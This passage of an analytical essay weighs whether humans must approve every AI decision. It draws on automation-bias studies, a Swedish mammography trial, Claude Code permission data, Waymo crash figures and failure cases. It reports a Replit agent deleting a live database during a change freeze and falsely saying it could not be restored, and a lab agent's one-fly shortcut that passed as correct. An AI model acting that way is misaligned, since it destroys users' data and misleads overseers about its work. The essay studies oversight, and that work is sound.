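The physicians had looked at the evidence before agreeing, and it misled them. The manufacturer's clerk has the same problem when she compares a fraudulent payment with a supplier record that the agent has already changed. Mitchell and colleagues point to earlier research in which people took citations or fluent writing as signs of accuracy. They also note that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. The physicians had answered first, whereas an approver normally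 starts from the AI's proposal.

An older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell to between 19.8% and 45.5%, depending on the radiologists' experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

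Human reviewers seem to do better when they are experienced and have enough time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathology experts, participants relied more on the AI's suggestions under time pressure and less if they had more professional experience. A company that replaces an experienced clerk with a junior one, and gives her 200 approvals to finish by lunchtime, should therefore expect its approval step to be less effective.

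Some results look much more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) presents a new AI system and reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted observations. Pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 of them and did harm by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 (0.2%).

That 0.2% is a share of all observations, including those where the AI was right and there was no mistake to adopt. The choice of denominator matters a great deal. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and the AI wrong. That is 35% of those decisions, but only 2.3% of all 736. A low share of all cases is good for patients, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer works as a safeguard, because if an AI is rarely wrong, even a reviewer who agrees with everything it proposes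 will rarely do harm.

### Fewer radiologists per mammogram

The studies so far mostly used planted errors or test questions. The Swedish MASAI trial tested reduced human review in real breast screening, with nearly 106,000 women.

In standard screening there, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the AI support in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were roughly the riskiest tenth. The radiologists could see the scores, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas. The score therefore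 determined how many radiologists read each examination, but radiologists still decided whether to call the woman back.

AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group, or about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. Screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, and false alarms didn't rise significantly.

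The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. The researchers used this measure because finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones. They decided in advance that AI support would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard screening.

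*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The best estimate is 12% fewer with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI support met the trial's standard for being no worse than screening without it, though the upper end of that interval was close to the limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The totals were indeed lower, at 82 with AI support and 93 without, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

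There is stronger evidence that AI support improved sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the increase in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers that screening found, and only a little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, and finding those could do more harm than good. Lång and colleagues mention this overdiagnosis as a possible side effect.

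The trial can't show that screening is safe without human approval, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also removed the second reading for most women while giving the remaining radiologist a risk score and sometimes marks on the image, and this help may have made up for the missing reading. Gommers said that the study doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The trial also used one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and mostly experienced radiologists.

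Still, MASAI is good evidence that an organisation can shift people's attention towards risky cases without making the whole process less safe, as measured by a standard set beforehand. Removing the radiologist from the lowest-risk mammograms would require another trial. An organisation could introduce an invoice agent in similar stages, with two clerks checking payments at first, then one for ordinary payments, and perhaps later none.

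### From a catch rate to a safe organisation

Researchers can measure a catch rate accurately when they plant the bad actions, because they know which ones the reviewer should have stopped. But an experiment with planted actions can't show how often an agent would attempt something dangerous in ordinary work, how much damage it would do, or whether anyone could reverse it. Two companies with equally inattentive approvers could have very different losses if one lets its agent work on a copy of its data and the other on the original.

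MASAI comes closer to measuring safety because it counted interval cancers, the ones that everyone missed. These are so rare that the trial needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up, and few companies could run a trial that large on an invoice agent.

A high catch rate may not be enough either. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a year, and an automated check stops each with the 89% probability from Anthropic's study. The chance that at least one gets through is about 69%. Also having a person review every action as well as Anthropic's testers did would lower that chance only to about 67%. A company might accept either risk if it can restore whatever the agent deletes, but it shouldn't if it couldn't survive the loss.

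## What records and surveys of working systems show

Anthropic has published figures on how people answer Claude Code's permission prompts when they use it on their own projects. These people have more to lose than the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

In a March 2026 account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic said that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. In August, when it announced auto mode as the default, it put the figure at 97%, so the share they refused had more than halved. Anthropic didn't explain the change. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, users may have become less careful, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

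### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex. Many probably do, but the rate alone can't show it, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. If 1% of the actions are harmful, as in the worked example, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%.

As before, p is the share of harmful actions and d is the reviewer's catch rate. If w is the share of harmless actions that she wrongly refuses, then:

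share of prompts refused = p × d + (1 − p) × w

With p at 1%, very different reviewers can all refuse 3% of prompts:

| Catch rate | Harmless actions wrongly refused | Prompts approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 97% |
| 13.6% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 97% |

A high approval rate would prove that reviewers miss many harmful actions only if such actions were common. If 10% of actions were harmful, a reviewer who refused 3% of all actions could catch at most 30% of the harmful ones.

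Someone who approves a prompt may have read it carefully, so users' settings are better evidence of commands running without review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any code run through an interpreter such as Python's, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

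Some of these users may work on copies of their files in a restricted environment, where a bad command can't do much damage, so they weren't necessarily reckless. But an organisation that tells its programmers to approve every command should check whether their settings still let them do so.

Users treat plans very differently from permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A rejection shows that the user has read the plan and compared it with what she wants, but not that she has caught anything dangerous, since she may simply want a different design. A plan is in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, whereas a permission prompt may interrupt her with a command she doesn't understand.

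Approving an agent's plan is different from approving its actions, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still delete the wrong folder. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also tried to compare how much harm occurs with manual approval and with auto mode. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for something easy to reverse, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked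 for the action.

In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, Claude took a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity Anthropic tested.

This result agrees with the experiment on testers, but it is much weaker evidence. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what else gets flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 10. If they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the safety systems also flag sessions in which auto mode blocked a dangerous command before it did harm. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers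 needed to rule this out.

Users also chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes infrastructure changes personally will have more chances to damage a live database. The AI grader may also have been biased towards auto mode, which is itself an AI model, because two models may classify the same actions as harmless.

The "manually approved" sessions may also include actions that no person approved, because many users had rules that let broad classes of commands through, and Anthropic doesn't say that it excluded their sessions. The comparison is therefore with manual approval as people practise it, which is what an organisation would probably get. In its March account, Anthropic said that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and the flagged sessions don't contradict that.

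### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much larger record, and outsiders can check some of it. Nobody approves the cars' steering or braking, so if the service is acceptably safe, an organisation can deploy AI safely without a human approving every decision.

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes over those miles with those of human drivers.

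| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row works out at about three crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58. This difference is weak evidence about deaths alone, because American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death and would have had only three or four deaths over this distance.

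Waymo made the comparison itself, though its crash data come from reports that it must file with the federal government. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The figures for human drivers come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts these figures to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police, but it makes no such correction for serious injuries. Without the correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

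A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Companies must report even trivial contact between an automated vehicle and another vehicle, which human drivers would rarely report. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). Waymo's cars had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

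*Rise of the machines* covers much less driving than Waymo's figures do. According to Carrier Management (2026), the study's crash rate for Waymo is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate there would have been about 200, so chance can't plausibly explain the overall result. The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study also relied on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily, and it calls its method of reading crash descriptions unsustainable as fleets grow.

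Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) raise a different problem, which is that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. This matters to anyone choosing between a Waymo and a careful driver in a new car, but less to the claim that human approval is necessary for safety, because most people already accept a ride with an ordinary driver in an ordinary car. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

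Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after Texas officials said its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Further incidents followed, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says the recall did not completely fix the problem. Because Waymo's cars run similar software, they can all make the same mistake until someone corrects it.

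#### What the remote staff do

Waymo employs people who help its cars from a distance, but they don't approve each driving decision. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described one incident in which a car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

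The software had stopped correctly, and the car drove on because of the mistaken human answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The incident shows that asking a person doesn't guarantee a better answer than the machine's default. Nobody has published how often Waymo's remote staff answer correctly, so there is no basis for concluding that they make its cars less safe.

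A Waymo car braked but hit a student who was crossing the road, causing minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The worker had no part in the decision to brake. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless car companies use such staff.

Waymo's cars drive without anyone approving their decisions, and by the available measures they are at least as safe as human drivers in the places where they operate. This seems to refute the claim that, as a general rule, a human must approve every AI decision for deployment to be safe. Human drivers sometimes break traffic laws that protect children, so demanding that a driverless car never do so would hold it to a standard they don't meet.

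However, Waymo's example doesn't show that every AI system can safely run unsupervised. A federal rule requires the company to report its crashes, regulators can demand recalls, and a school district noticed and reported the bus problem. An organisation that deploys an agent to write its contracts will probably have no comparable record of the agent's mistakes.

### Correct results from bad methods

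In some kinds of work, people can overlook a failure even when they are looking for one. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code did ordinary research tasks.

For one task, the laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off. The agent had to work out whether the flies moved at different speeds when the light was on. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group.

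That fly happened to move at nearly the group's average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists at first counted it as a success. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's method. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". If the fly had been less typical, the same method would have produced a wrong answer that looked just as neat.

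Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB, another language, counts from one. If an agent moved data between them without adjusting for this, every label would shift by one video frame. The code would run without errors and the graph would still look plausible.

A scientist who approved only the final output could easily miss both mistakes. Approving every step would give her a chance to catch them, but she would have to spot the missing average or the shifted frame among everything else the agent did, which can be a lot to read. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Most people would need about half an hour to read that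 log.

The lead researcher found a quicker check for the leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both to see whether the lines rose and fell in turn. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. This took expertise, because he had to know which feature of a fly's walk would reveal a mistake, but he didn't have to read every action. The check would miss a shift of one frame, because the lines would still alternate.

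The scientists also disagreed about how much to tell the agent in advance. Detailed instructions might prevent mistakes, but one of them worried that they could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run. Giving away the solution is fine outside a test, but someone still has to know it and write it down, which is part of the work the organisation hoped to delegate.

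Passi and Singh conclude that human oversight will always be necessary, but they don't mean that a person must approve every action. They say that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review everything, an argument close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Passi and Singh's evidence is a few detailed cases from a laboratory that was testing agents, not relying on their results, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen. The cases show that experts with an interest in finding an agent's mistakes can be satisfied at first by a result that happens to be correct.

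### Whether overseers lose their skill

Spotting the one-fly shortcut takes someone who knows how to do the analysis properly. In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues, including Passi, argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose the knowledge, judgement and skill they need for oversight, because the agents now do the task. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument extends Bainbridge's point about operators who get out of practice.

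Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could make the agent worse. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and a company treats their approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then find mistakes harder to notice and approve more of them, and those approvals would go into the next round of training. They present this loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

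Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent differs from judging search results, which people learned to do. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise while its plan is still changing. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the next generation of agents arrives. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but think they would not be enough, because users rarely read every detail and an explanation can be wrong or can persuade someone to trust a bad result.

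The claim that overseeing AI agents damages people's ability to oversee them is plausible, but it goes further than much of the evidence for it, which concerns people who use AI to do their work rather than people who oversee agents. For example, the paper cites early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, but these findings don't measure how well those people would catch an agent's errors.

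A study of colonoscopies comes closer, because it measured doctors' skill on real patients. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen while the doctor examined the bowel. Doctors still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare their unaided performance in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

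Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. If working with AI caused the fall, these doctors became considerably worse at finding adenomas without it within months, even though each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

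But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, lower than the rate without AI in the earlier period. The difference could be chance, but it is weak evidence that the patients or the workload had also changed.

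The colonoscopy doctors were also still doing the examination themselves while AI pointed things out. An approver does less of the task, so she might lose her skill faster or lose a different skill. Nobody seems to have followed approvers of an agent's work over months and tested them on planted errors.

A company that tests its clerk with planted invoices should repeat the test, because a clerk who stops 80% of them in January may stop fewer in December. If the company removes her altogether, it may lose the skill even faster, along with the only person who can take over when the agent fails. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to help people stay competent rather than remove them.

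### What companies say they do

Few companies report outcomes, but some surveys cover their policies. Zapier's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* surveyed 518 executives on how much human approval their companies required for AI-powered work.

| Policy | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Approve every AI action that people can feasibly review | 26% |
| Approve most actions | 29% |
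| Step in only for high-stakes actions | 30% |
| No human approval | 15% |

About three quarters of these companies say they don't require approval of everything, even where it is feasible. The other quarter may also make exceptions, because a company can decide that approval isn't "feasible" for actions its agents take too quickly or too often. These figures also come from executives describing policy, which may differ from practice. In another Zapier survey, 79% of executives said that employees work around their companies' AI rules, and the settings of Claude Code's users suggest how that might happen.

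Zapier sells software that lets a person approve steps in an automated process, so it benefits if companies want some approval but not too much. It surveyed only executives whose companies already had a policy on governing AI. Zapier doesn't say when it ran the survey or how it found participants. The figures are probably fair evidence that practice varies a lot, but not a reliable estimate for companies in general.

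In Zapier's survey, 38% of the executives said that using AI without human review had already had negative consequences for their company, most commonly time spent correcting or redoing work. Yet among executives whose companies had had AI-related problems, 49% said they had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of the others. Zapier suggests that overloaded reviewers may be rubber-stamping AI output, or that companies that watch AI closely notice more problems. Another possible explanation is that companies that use AI heavily have both more problems and more oversight.

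Zapier claims that companies approving every feasible action "aren't getting better output" than those that intervene only when the stakes are high, but its article includes no comparison of the two groups' results.

### What review costs

Cost is easier to estimate, though the best-known figure is weakly supported. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* says that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of using an AI agent for a customer service task in a bank, while the model's processing makes up 20 to 25%. McKinsey, which sells advice on this subject, attributes figures like these to its own analysis and doesn't explain how it measured them. It also says processing costs much more in tasks such as writing code, so the percentages don't apply to agents in general.

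That large share doesn't necessarily mean that people check everything. For a related job, opening accounts for new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review only 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. If both sets of figures applied to the same agent, and review costs rose in proportion to the number of runs reviewed, checking every run would multiply the variable cost by roughly four to eight. McKinsey estimates that agents can cut the total cost of opening an account from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30. Universal review could therefore use up most of the saving, depending on how much of the cost is variable. These very rough figures illustrate the first step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that approving every decision takes away much of the benefit of automation.

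A later McKinsey report, described in The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, lists measures that could together cut the cost of AI agents for preventing financial crime by more than half. One is checking a sample of outputs instead of all of them. McKinsey warns that regulated banks need to consider this carefully.

In the same report, one bank that tested AI for taking on new customers set a minimum accuracy of 80%. An agent that only just met that standard would get one output in five wrong, and a reviewer who checked a random tenth of the outputs would miss about 90% of the errors. The bank could use a sample that small to estimate how often the agent is wrong, but most of the mistakes would go uncorrected, so it should switch to sampling only when it can tolerate them.

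## Case reports: failures with and without a human approver, and errors a human stopped

Error rates and survey answers don't show how a particular approval step came to fail, or what else might have prevented the harm. Case reports sometimes do. Some of the best-known cases involve software much simpler than modern AI, but the person who had to approve its output, or didn't have to, was in much the same position as the manufacturer's clerk. Four questions help to compare them:

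1. Did a person have to approve the decision before it took effect?
2. Did that person have the time, information and authority to refuse?
3. Would a careful reviewer have caught the error?
4. Would another control have caught it?

The last question matters most for the necessity claim, since harm that another control would have prevented doesn't show that approval was necessary.

### Cigna's insurance denials

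Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, were signing denials in batches without opening patients' files. A system called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the procedures Cigna accepted for it and flagged any mismatch. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

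That is about 100 hours of work. At three minutes per claim, the work would have taken 15,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 40 doctors full time for the two months.

Cigna says the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes, so only the denials, which can hurt patients, needed a doctor's signature. This selective approval was sensible in principle, but if the reports are accurate, the doctors had neither the time nor the information to judge the denials they were signing.

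Cost seems to have been the reason. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and then a doctor looked at it, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than proper review would have cost.

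This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predict, except that fatigue didn't cause the doctors' rubber-stamping. Alan Muney, the executive whose team created the list, said that PXDX claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Requiring doctors to open each file might have helped patients even if the doctors never caught a mistake, because Cigna would have gone back to paying the small claims.

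It is less clear how many mistakes a careful reviewer would have caught. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed his case individually and wrongly upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. A doctor who didn't work for Cigna then decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

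One case can't show how many of the other denials were wrong, and neither can appeals, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Muney says the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Sending a random sample of denials to outside doctors would have given a good estimate of how many were wrong, and Cigna could have used their findings to correct its list.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody lost care. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) also denied that PXDX is an "algorithm".

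The courts haven't settled the dispute. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He allowed some plaintiffs to pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he did so because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. That August, two named plaintiffs and Cigna asked the court in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) for more time to prepare the case.

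If ProPublica's account is right, the Cigna case shows that human approval isn't sufficient for safety. It isn't evidence about whether approval is necessary, because a person approved every denial.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI "hallucinations". The firm admitted to fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code.

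Sullivan & Cromwell didn't follow its own protocols or properly review the citations before filing the motion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review process then also missed the errors.

The firm's lawyers had much more power to catch the mistakes than Cigna's doctors seem to have had. They could look up any case in the motion, and nobody could have filed it without them. They may have been short of time because it was an emergency motion, but the reports of the firm's letter don't show it blaming the deadline.

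A careful reviewer would almost certainly have caught the fabricated cases, because lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, did. Those lawyers had a good reason to look, since an opponent's mistakes help their own client. However, the motion asked in part for *ex parte* relief, which a judge can grant without first hearing the other side. An opponent's scrutiny is a poor substitute for the firm's own in such cases, because the judge may act before the opponent has read the motion.

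Software could also have done part of the job. A program that looked up every citation in a legal database would flag cases that don't exist. It would have more trouble detecting when a real case doesn't support the point a lawyer cites it for, so someone would still need to read the real cases.

Like Cigna's case, this one refutes only the claim that human approval is sufficient. It also weakens the Understanding AI essay's reassurance that lawyers learned to check before filing once some had got into trouble. This firm had a reputation to protect and written rules about checking, and they weren't enough, though one filing doesn't show that the profession as a whole hasn't learned.

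### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best example in this section of harm that followed when an organisation took people out of a decision. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It used fixed rules, not machine learning.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this happened, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes its report at length. Before Robodebt, the welfare department used computers to compare the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office, but a mismatch only led to a review. Each year staff opened the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before anyone had to repay anything, an officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked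 the employer for exact figures.

Robodebt asked people to explain the mismatch online instead. If they didn't reply, or couldn't prove what they had earned, the system took the income their employer had reported and spread it evenly over the period, often a whole year. It then treated any excess over what they had declared as hidden earnings. Even people who correctly confirmed their yearly income online could receive a debt calculated this way.

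Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully declared no income while on benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so the averaging was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

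By late January 2017, 76% of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

In Robodebt's online phase, nobody had to approve a debt. An officer who followed the old procedure would have caught the mistake in the example by asking for the employer's fortnightly figures. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission concluded that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm". Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) argue in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that saving money can't justify removing human oversight altogether.

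This is good evidence that human approval can prevent harm, but weaker evidence that every decision needs it, because an approver who had to apply the new rule would have made the same mistake. In 2015 the department ran a version in which staff handled the cases manually, and that version also used the tax data to raise debts when people didn't respond. The old procedure was safer because staff had to find out what a person had earned. A computer could have followed the same rule by requesting fortnightly figures and never raising a debt from an average alone.

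The old kind of review also couldn't have covered all the cases the government wanted to pursue. The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments, which staff would have needed about 43 years to review at 20,000 files a year. That was a good reason not to pursue most of them, and the Royal Commission thought the files staff had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money anyway.

People did approve the scheme as a whole, and several others had a chance to stop it. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 left out the averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income wouldn't change. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Members of an administrative tribunal later set aside individual debts because an average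 couldn't prove that anyone owed money, but the department kept using averages in other cases.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. (The Commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities and didn't refer either official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.)

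The people who had the authority to stop Robodebt lacked the right information, and some people who knew more did not have the authority or will to intervene. Ministers signed a proposal that didn't describe the scheme they were approving. This is a problem for anyone who argues that a human must approve every AI decision and counts a signature at the launch as that approval.

Other controls would probably have worked. Murray and colleagues point out that the calculation was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable. A trial on a few hundred people with known payslips would have exposed the error, but the department launched the online system without properly evaluating its pilots. The department would also have stopped most of the harm if it had acted on the first tribunal decisions.

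### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a programming agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

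Lemkin had a rule that he must approve every change, but the rule was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the software held the command back until he answered. He had the authority to refuse and knew he didn't want to lose his data, but he had no chance to refuse before the command ran.

He would probably have caught the error if he had seen a clear prompt to confirm deleting the database. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but they weren't looking at their own companies' data.

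The agent later produced messages saying that it had "panicked". These are poor evidence of what went wrong, although some reports treated them as a confession, because the agent had also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, and he then restored it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones, improved its system for undoing changes, and planned a mode in which the agent can only discuss and plan. Separate databases would have protected the live data even if the agent ignored its instructions and Lemkin was not paying attention.

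The Replit case therefore can't show that human approval is insufficient for safety, because nobody approved the deletion. It also doesn't support the claim that approval is necessary, because a technical barrier would have prevented the deletion. It does show that an organisation shouldn't rely on an agent to ask for approval, and that something outside the agent has to enforce the requirement.

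### Petrov and the open-source maintainer

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether this was an attack. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

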